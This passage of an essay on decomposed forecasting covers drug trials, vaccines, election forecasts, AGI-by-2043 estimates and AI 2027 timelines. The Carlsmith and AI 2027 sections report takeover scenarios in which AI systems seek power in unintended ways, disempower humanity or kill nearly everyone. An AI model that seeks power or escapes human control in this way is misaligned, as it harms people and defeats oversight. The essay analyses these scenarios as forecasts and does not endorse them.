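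AI could improve the odds at some steps more than others. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs found with AI had passed Phase 1 trials 80 to 90 percent of the time and Phase 2 trials about 40 percent of the time, though on a very small sample. With an 85 percent pass rate in Phase 1 and the usual rates afterwards, the overall chance of success rises from 7.9 to 12.9 percent. If the 40 percent rate in Phase 2 also holds up, the overall chance reaches about 18 percent, more than double the usual rate, though more than four in five drugs would still fail.

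Faster drug discovery does little to shorten human testing, because doctors must still wait to see what happens to patients. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug. Human testing began in late 2021 and has lasted nearly five years, with three or four more to go.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Forecasts of Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In June 2020 Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a vaccine would be available to the general public. The experts' best guess was around September 2021, and the soonest they thought plausible was June 2021. American regulators authorised the first vaccine on December 11, 2020, and every American adult was eligible for one by April 19, 2021.

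The experts had good reason to be cautious. Vaccines usually took around ten years to develop, and the mumps vaccine, the fastest well-known example, had taken about four. But those projects were carried out one step at a time. A company would finish one trial, study the results, raise money for the next, and build a factory only when it knew that the vaccine worked.

In 2020 developers of Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the steps. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on March 16, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech merged their trial phases into one continuous study. Companies, many of them with government money, made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

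In an invented example, a vaccine's trials take eight months, building its factory takes ten and the regulator's review takes three. Done one after another, these steps take 21 months, but they take only 11 if the company builds the factory during the trials and review. The risk is that the money spent on the factory is lost if the vaccine fails. Governments accepted that risk because each month of delay did so much harm. A forecaster working from past projects could have listed every step correctly and still predicted a date far too late by assuming that nobody would pay to overlap them.

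Overlap was one of several reasons, some of which were apparent in June 2020 while others were luck. Work on earlier coronaviruses had already taught researchers how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine, so one difficult prerequisite was in place before the pandemic began. The virus was also spreading fast, which let the large trials finish quickly. Pfizer's trial of some 43,000 people had the 170 cases it needed by November. Several types of vaccine were in development, so one failure would not have ended the effort.

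Reaching wide use again took longer than developing a working product. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

Overlapping the steps does not help when one of them keeps failing. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tested many candidates, several in large trials, but regulators have not yet licensed one.

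## Forecasts that multiply a list of steps

Some forecasters apply the chain rule explicitly by listing the steps to an event, giving each a probability and multiplying. Readers can then check every number, which they can't do with a single overall guess, but the product is often so low that critics suspect the multiple-stage fallacy. Three much-discussed forecasts of this kind concern an American election, AI that can do nearly all work, and a catastrophe from AI.

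### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all of the early campaign, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made the chance of surviving all six at best 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent.

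By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but bettors on prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent. Trump then won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, the endgame, which would have been a fight at the party convention.

Silver's 25 percent is better evidence of a mistake than his 2 percent. An event with a 2 percent chance happens one time in fifty, so the nomination alone can't show that the forecast was bad. But by March, Trump was in the situation for which Silver had set the later probabilities, and their product, 25 percent, was a third of the market's figure. Some of the gap may come from news that nobody could have had in August, such as the size of Trump's early wins.

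Morris (2016) reported that Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13 percent by early January. In May, Silver wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate", as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Giving each stage 70 percent instead of 50 produces 12 percent, so on Silver's later view his estimate for the average stage was about 20 points too low. He blamed himself for acting like a pundit instead of building a statistical model. Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time.

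### Is the method at fault?

Yudkowsky made Silver's forecast a leading example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which forecasters don't adjust each step's probability enough for the success of earlier steps, overlook alternative routes to the outcome, and assign middling probabilities. The market's 75 percent in March might have reflected roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those two figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them. He concludes that nobody should use the method if even Silver gets it wrong.

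The chain rule is exact, so a bad result can come only from a bad list of steps or a bad probability. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, but he claims that people get these inputs wrong in the same direction so regularly that they would do better without the method, and that claim needs evidence.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics was Yudkowsky's other example, argued that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. He offered a large class of cases where it helps: businesses routinely predict how many potential customers will buy by estimating the share who pass each step and multiplying. Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the overall rate.

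But the business example makes the method look better than it is. A company can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, as drug companies can with trial phases, so the rates are automatically conditional on the earlier steps. Someone forecasting a one-off event has to imagine that the earlier steps succeeded. Kaufman concedes that this is very hard and a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. The first version of his own forecast contained so many categories of "other" problems that together they had a 75 percent chance of ruining the plan. He later corrected this.

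### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4 percent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI more strictly, as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the task needs one.

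The contest judges put the chance at between about 10 and 45 percent. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer were not sceptical of AI in general, and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had a doctorate in semiconductor physics, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

| Step, by 2043 and given the earlier steps | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
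| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | People learn many skills over decades, one experience at a time |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | This needs about a 100,000-fold improvement |
| Manufacturers make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Robots are far worse than human bodies but improving |
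| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | Easy if AGI needs little computing, nearly impossible if it needs a lot |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments would react to threatened jobs and security |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI might advise people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, the source of most AI chips |
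| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become easier to cause |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | Severe ones come about every 200 years, and half would cause a long enough delay |

The 60 percent probability for algorithms reflects slow progress on four tasks that look easier than AGI: walking, simulating a worm with 302 nerve cells, driving, and reading medical scans. Of the 31 forecasts of self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, 27 had already proved too early.

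The learning step is about how long AI would take to learn complex jobs. People need 20 to 30 years of experience to do these jobs, and much of it has to come in sequence. An AI chef that must taste one soufflé before improving the next can't get through a hundred any faster than a human chef. AI that appeared in the 2030s and learned this way would miss the deadline. Realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies practising in parallel might speed up learning, but the paper argues that these probably would not work quickly enough across the whole economy.

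The authors estimated that a robot body lasting 20,000 hours could cost about $200,000 and add only $10 to each hour of work. Doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year. The authors invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100 percent for this step, which raises the overall probability from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

The chip estimate also assumes that AI does a tenth of the world's work. Training and running that AI might take between 300,000 and a billion wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. In early 2023 Nvidia's AI chips used about 20,000 wafers a year, and a new factory takes three to five years to build.

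The probabilities of the five technical and production steps multiply to 1.1 percent, and those of the five steps about avoiding derailment multiply to 38 percent. The forecast would therefore be only 1.1 percent even with no chance of war, regulation or any other derailment. The typical step has a probability of about 58 percent, and ten such steps multiply to 0.4 percent. For the forecast to reach 10 percent, the bottom of the judges' range, the typical step would need a probability of 79 percent.

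### How the cost estimate became 16 percent

The running-cost step has the lowest probability and the most detailed derivation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began by estimating that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate they reviewed, had used 10^15 to 10^16. Their figure is higher mainly because they treated a real nerve cell as about a thousand times more complex than an artificial one and counted its calculations about 100 times a second, although it fires only about once a second.

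They then priced that much computing. The best AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, could do about 10^15 useful calculations a second for perhaps $2.50 an hour at large scale. A brain's worth of computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Getting to $25 an hour would take a roughly 100,000-fold improvement from better chips, software that needs less computing than a brain, or both.

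For chips, they gave a 2 percent chance to no improvement, 50 percent to a tenfold gain, 40 percent to a hundredfold gain, 6 percent to a thousandfold gain and 2 percent to a larger one. The recent trend, continued for 15 years, would give a gain of about 38-fold. For software, they said they did not know how much computing AGI will need, so they spread the probability evenly over ten bands, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 50 combinations, and those that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16 percent.

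Nearly all of the 16 percent comes from cases in which AI needs at most a thousandth of a brain's computing. The figure also depends on counting several combinations in the grid at almost exactly $25 an hour as failures. Those combinations account for nearly 10 percent of the probability, so counting them as successes would raise the step's probability to about 25 percent and the whole forecast to 0.6 percent.

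The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. With Cotra's lower figure and everything else unchanged, the same grid gives about 66 percent, and the whole forecast rises to 1.6 percent. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because AI that needed so little computing would also need fewer chips. Still, even if the critics were entirely right about the biggest technical dispute, the forecast would only quadruple, and the other steps would keep it low.

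### Defence and objections

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but denied making either of the usual errors.

They said their steps were general enough to cover almost any way of building AGI. Their only rigid assumption was that the AI would run on ordinary silicon transistors. They estimated the chance of a rival technology at 0.3 percent by multiplying three more steps: a 20 percent chance that somebody invents a better device by about 2035, a 5 percent chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30 percent chance that manufacturers can scale it up in time.

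They said they had set the conditional probabilities by imagining a world already on its way to AGI. Companies in that world would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, which raised the probabilities of those steps. Governments would also be more frightened, which lowered the probabilities of avoiding war and regulation.

Critics questioned what the 60 percent for algorithms covers. One asked whether it meant a 40 percent chance that no algorithm available in 2043 could produce AGI even with unlimited time and computing, which seemed surprisingly high. Sanders answered that the 40 percent was the chance of lacking algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. But the next two steps cover the time AI needs to learn and the computing it needs to run. If the first step already includes some of that, their probabilities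 should be higher. Raising the learning step from 40 to 80 percent would double the forecast to 0.8 percent.

The same critic argued that success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another, and gave the example of five uncertain quantities that each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is 1 in 2. Sanders replied that the essay multiplied conditional probabilities. This method accounts for steps that succeed or fail together, but it works less well for steps that can compensate for each other, unless the steps are truly necessary as written. Within the cost step, better software can compensate for slow progress in chips, but the essay mostly requires each step to succeed separately.

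Sanders accepted that AI might first become excellent at AI research and then learn other jobs quickly. AI that speeds up research is probably the most important common cause in the forecast, because it would help with algorithms, learning, chips and robots together.

### Adding a common cause

How much a common cause matters depends on whether the published probabilities already allow for it. Suppose they don't, and each is an average over two possible worlds. AI greatly speeds up research by the mid-2030s in the favourable world, which has a 25 percent chance, but not in the other. The figures below are invented, but each pair averages to the probability in the essay.

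| Step | Favourable world (25%) | Other world (75%) | Average, as in the essay | Correct figure given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 90% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast learning | 85% | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| Running cost | 40% | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Robots | 90% | 50% | 60% | 86% |
| Chips and power | 85% | 33% | 46% | 82% |
| All five | 23% | 0.2% | 1.1% if multiplied | 6.0% |

Multiplying the five steps' probabilities within each world and then averaging the results gives 6.0 percent, compared with 1.1 percent. Multiplying that 6.0 percent by the essay's 38 percent chance of avoiding derailment gives a forecast of 2.3 percent, nearly six times the original.

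The last column shows what fully conditional estimates would look like in this example. Once algorithms, fast learning and low running costs are in place, the favourable world is very likely, so the estimates for robots and chips should be above 80 percent. The essay gives 60 percent for robots and 46 percent for chips. The authors say their figures are conditional, and they may have thought a favourable world less likely than this example assumes. A reader who thinks it much more likely than they did should expect a far higher total.

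A very low estimate also has to allow for mistakes in the argument itself. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) sets this out for estimates of catastrophic risk. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(event) = P(event given A) × P(A) + P(event given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the ten-step argument is sound, and would forecast 10 percent, the bottom of the judges' range, if it isn't. The reader's combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.4 percent + 0.1 × 10 percent, or about 1.4 percent. Most of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which adding an eleventh step or refining the other ten can't remove.

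### The technical steps in late 2026

The forecast itself can't be scored yet, because more than 16 years remain. The technical steps have moved at different speeds since 2023.

- **Algorithms.** AI models have become far better at reasoning and programming. Among the essay's four discouraging examples, driving is now a business, while hospitals still need radiologists. No system can do nearly all human work, so the step isn't complete, though 60 percent now looks too low.
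- **Learning.** Models now acquire many skills by practising in parallel on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for mathematics and programming. Sanders's example of a hard case was teaching children to swim, and there the difficulty remains.
- **Running cost.** AI does many office tasks for far less than $25 an hour, without anything like the computing that the essay attributes to a brain. Nobody can yet price AI that does nearly all work.
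- **Robots.** Production of general-purpose robots is nowhere near tens of millions a year, and most manual jobs still need people.
- **Chips and power.** Nvidia's data-centre sales ran at about $16 billion a year in early 2023 and passed $50 billion in a single quarter in late 2025. Higher prices account for part of the rise, so wafer production has grown more slowly.

If 2043 passes without transformative AGI, that will be only weak evidence for the 0.4 percent forecast over a 10 percent forecast, which also put non-arrival at 90 percent. If transformative AGI does arrive by then, the 10 percent forecast will have given the event 25 times the probability. The separate steps are more informative because people can check them years earlier, which is an advantage of publishing them.

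### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Forecasts with fewer steps cause the same arguments. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith divided the scenario into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

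Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, to review the report premise by premise. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. The table gives the median of their final answers.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
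|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
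| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Unlike the overall estimates, the breakdown shows where they disagreed. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first four gives similar results, 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters. Most of the difference between their overall estimates comes from the fifth premise, which Carlsmith put at 40 percent and the superforecasters at 5 percent. The superforecasters apparently thought it quite possible that AI would cause enormous damage and very likely that people would then regain control.

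The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of the probabilities they gave for the premises. The multiple-stage fallacy, which Good Judgment's survey asked about directly, would produce such a gap. But multiplying medians can also cause a gap, because the product of the group's median answers need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat. The reviewers' written arguments had little effect on him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about events decades away. He also regards the sixth premise as mostly philosophical, so a forecasting record is less relevant to it.

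Other reviewers thought the list format itself made catastrophe look unlikely. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, was assessing much the same danger as Carlsmith, who had multiplied the conditions for disaster. Soares argued that several things must all go right for humanity to survive, so the long list should be of conditions for survival. He put the probability of catastrophe above 77 percent.

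A forecaster can test for this problem by listing the conditions for an outcome and the conditions for avoiding it. Someone who gives 50 percent to each of six conditions for catastrophe, and to each of six conditions for avoiding it, gets less than 2 percent for each outcome. The two totals should add up to 100 percent, because one of the outcomes must happen. The mismatch shows that middling guesses have determined the answer, though it doesn't show which list is wrong.

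Carlsmith partly allows for missing routes by treating a premise-based estimate as a lower bound. The six premises describe one kind of catastrophe by 2070, but AI could cause a disaster in other ways or at a later date. The superforecasters' answers to a broader question show how much this can matter. They gave a 40 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their estimate for the six premises, for a wider event with a deadline 130 years later.

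### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Researchers have tested decomposition much less than its popularity suggests. In a 2006 review quoted by the online writer niplav (2024), Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on it from the previous 25 years. Only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole question directly. Many advocates had assumed that smaller questions are easier, or valued decomposition for the record of reasoning it leaves.

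The positive results in the review came mainly from sales-type data. Edmundson found in 1990 that people extrapolated a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In 2005 Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson found a similar benefit when several special events disturbed a series at once and people estimated each effect separately. Goodwin and Wright warned in 1993 that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people. Niplav points out that none of this is close to multiplying ten probabilities about an uninvented technology.

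In April 2019, for *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain three questions about the probabilities of events, including whether the British prime minister Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first estimated the probability directly. Then they estimated the chance of winning May would need before she called an election, and her actual chance of winning. The researchers combined these two answers with four different formulas.

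Three of the four formulas gave more accurate forecasts than the direct estimates. The fourth did worse. It assumed that people always choose the better option and so nearly always produced 0 or 100 percent. The formulas seemed to help the weakest forecasters and harm the best. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than always answering 50 percent.

Greater caution probably explains part of the gain. One successful formula can't produce an answer below 27 or above 73 percent, whatever the participant believes, so it prevents extreme mistakes. Multiplying a long list of probabilities does the opposite, moving the answer towards zero. With only three events, the results also depend heavily on how those three turned out.

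AI models allow larger experiments, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in two ways. niplav tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's release. In one version, the model gave only a probability. In the other, it listed necessary and sufficient conditions, estimated the probability of each given the previous ones, and multiplied the probabilities. On a log score, where closer to zero is better, the multiplied forecasts scored −0.206 and the direct ones −0.439. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 81 percent when it multiplied conditions and 64 percent when it answered directly.

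That is a large gain, and niplav had thought it 75 percent likely that direct forecasts would do better. But the model was allowed to reason before answering only in the decomposed version. The questions may also have favoured low answers, since only about 30 percent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to yes. A method that lowers probabilities could therefore score well there even if its forecasts were not better reasoned. niplav suspects that the method does lower them, but that the benefit of clearer thinking outweighs this.

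*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline, in which the model already had web research. For each of 500 questions about late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller, related questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results before giving its final probability. Its average squared error fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, but the version with smaller questions had the lower error in 94 percent of resamplings of the data.

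This supports asking smaller questions more than it supports multiplying the answers. Gemini used the smaller forecasts as evidence, with no fixed rule for combining them. The extra research may account for the gain, particularly because it was done two days later. The improvement was also entirely in calibration, and the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

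Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution had announced that it intended to do something, the answer to questions about whether it would do so within three months was almost always no. The announcement made the event sound close, but the institution still had to complete its usual, unstated procedures.

niplav calculates that a direct test on people, with four forecasters producing 70 forecasts, would take less than six hours. The forecasters would choose at random between multiplying conditional probabilities and using some other method. Seventy forecasts are probably too few, since Bosse and colleagues still had overlapping ranges after 500 questions. Results on questions that resolve within months would also reveal little about forecasts that run to 2043 or 2070, whose later steps depend on conditions nobody has yet seen.

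## Models of when AI research will be automated

A forecaster can estimate how long each prerequisite will take and add up the times, instead of multiplying the prerequisites' probabilities. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI could come to outperform the best people at every mental task by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its dates several times and published its reasons, so readers can see which assumptions changed the forecast.

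### A detailed story and its probability

In the scenario, AI speeds up progress in AI software to 1.5 times its usual pace by early 2026 and fully automates coding in early 2027. China steals the leading company's model. About a year after automating coding, AI has taken over the rest of AI research and improved itself until it far surpasses people. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

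Each of these details lowers the probability that the whole story comes true. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He says vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but a concrete one gives other people something to build on or dispute. The authors tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as the date and whether AI would develop harmful goals, then filled in many details they knew were unlikely. For example, they specified exactly which goals the AI would have, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

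Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and a 15 percent chance that, if it arrives, it will have those particular goals. The chance of both is 3 percent, and including the theft and the ending would lower it further. Showing that the full story is improbable therefore does little to discredit the date.

Choosing the most likely event at every point would have distorted the story in another way. If an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or 67 percent. Lifland thinks the story should probably have included more surprises.

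The year in the title of *AI 2027* was not the group's median estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of about 2027 when the work began in 2024, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031. Most of the team thought 2027 was one of the likeliest single years, which is consistent with a later median because AI could also take decades to arrive.

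### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The group explained its dates in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder. In the forecast, this means AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget.

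Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. The best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6, close to the median of 0.66 for people given eight hours. They treated the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best people, and a curve fitted to past scores reached that point in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates.

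| Gap after the benchmark | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without tests to check against | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
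| Anything else ("unknown unknowns") | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes the one before it, so the times between milestones are added together. In their simulation, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that if an AI closes one gap quickly, it will tend to close the others quickly too, which avoids the error of treating linked steps as independent.

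The catch-all row makes up 9 to 20 percent of the totals. People gave such a category far too little weight in the fault-tree experiments, but doubling Lifland's figure would add less than six months. His uncertainty about the gap for month-long tasks mattered much more, because his 80 percent interval ran from two months to 12 years.

Adding Lifland's 42.5 months to a benchmark date in 2026 gives a superhuman coder in about 2030, or later, since a gap that is slow to close can take years longer than expected. His model's median was earlier, 2028, mainly because it assumed that AI speeds up AI research along the way. The speedup was small at first. An AI that saturated the benchmark might raise researchers' productivity by 50 percent, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce this to about 15 percent faster progress in algorithms. Algorithms supply about half of AI progress,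 so overall progress would be only 7 or 8 percent faster. The speedup had to become much larger later to bring the median forward to 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic stated at the top of the document that they assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch also each gave a separate forecast that accounted for factors the models left out. These forecasts were later than the models' forecasts, at 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch.

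### What critics disputed

Much of the criticism concerned a simpler model in the same document, based on time horizons. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as how long people take to do the hardest tasks it can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 the best AI could do 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, about 16 doublings away.

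At a constant pace, 16.3 doublings take 73 months and end in 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this kind of growth a probability of about half. They gave another 40 to 45 percent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The time for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

For 16.3 doublings, this gives 37 months, or spring 2028. The choice of curve changes the date by three years, even without accounting for AI speeding up research.

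Under the accelerating curve, the formula approaches 45 months as n grows and never exceeds it, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whatever the requirement. The starting point hardly matters. If the AI of 2025 could have done only tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, it would reach a horizon of ten years only eight months later than from its actual starting point. Critics concluded that the early dates came from the assumed curve and depended little on the data. They also objected that the first version fixed the 10 percent with no allowance for uncertainty.

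Lifland replied in the interview that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. This makes an upward bend plausible but doesn't show when it will come. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation and that he had set the curve partly by his own sense of how hard the longer tasks were. The group's later model has a range of possible curves.

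A critic of the list of gaps argued in *Comments on AI 2027* that people are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover more gaps after closing the ones they listed. One respondent pointed out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from human work, but agreed that people had once made the same mistake about chess. FutureSearch's forecasters accepted the list, but argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that AI could saturate RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder. Their estimates are the largest in most rows of the table.

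Other critics called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, under which the work that stays slow limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Besides writing code, AI researchers choose which experiments to run and wait for scarce chips to run them. The forecast allowed for scarce chips, as the cut from 50 to 15 percent shows, and gave separate times for automating coding and the rest of research. But the scenario requires the whole process to become many times faster within a year, and nobody had observed anything like that in 2025.

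Lifland also argues that if the earlier steps go quickly, the later ones are likely to as well. If companies automate coding soon, that will show that it took less computing and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the remaining steps will probably take less too. Because the steps share this cause, a fast sequence and a slow one are both more probable than they would be if the steps were independent.

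Another prerequisite is that companies keep adding chips and researchers at the present rate. Lifland doesn't expect them to do so into the 2030s, because investment cannot keep growing so fast. The group's newer model therefore measures progress against computing and algorithms instead of time, so the trend slows if growth in those inputs slows.

### Later, then sooner

In May 2025, within weeks of publication, Lifland changed both models in response to feedback, and their median dates for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. A new model in December pushed the forecast for the automation of coding back a further three to five years. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), much of this change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

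*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the group's scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 because growth in computing and staff would slow.

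The 65 percent is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, the scenario forecast a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. METR's time horizons kept pace with the central run of the April 2025 model, but grew at only 66 percent of the pace in the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

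The forecast dates then moved earlier. From this point the group forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates below are medians.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
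| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

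In August the group added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. At that rate the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

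That result is sensitive to the first number. METR had measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. Lifland and his co-authors were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, but remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that coding would not be automated by October 2070.

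### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

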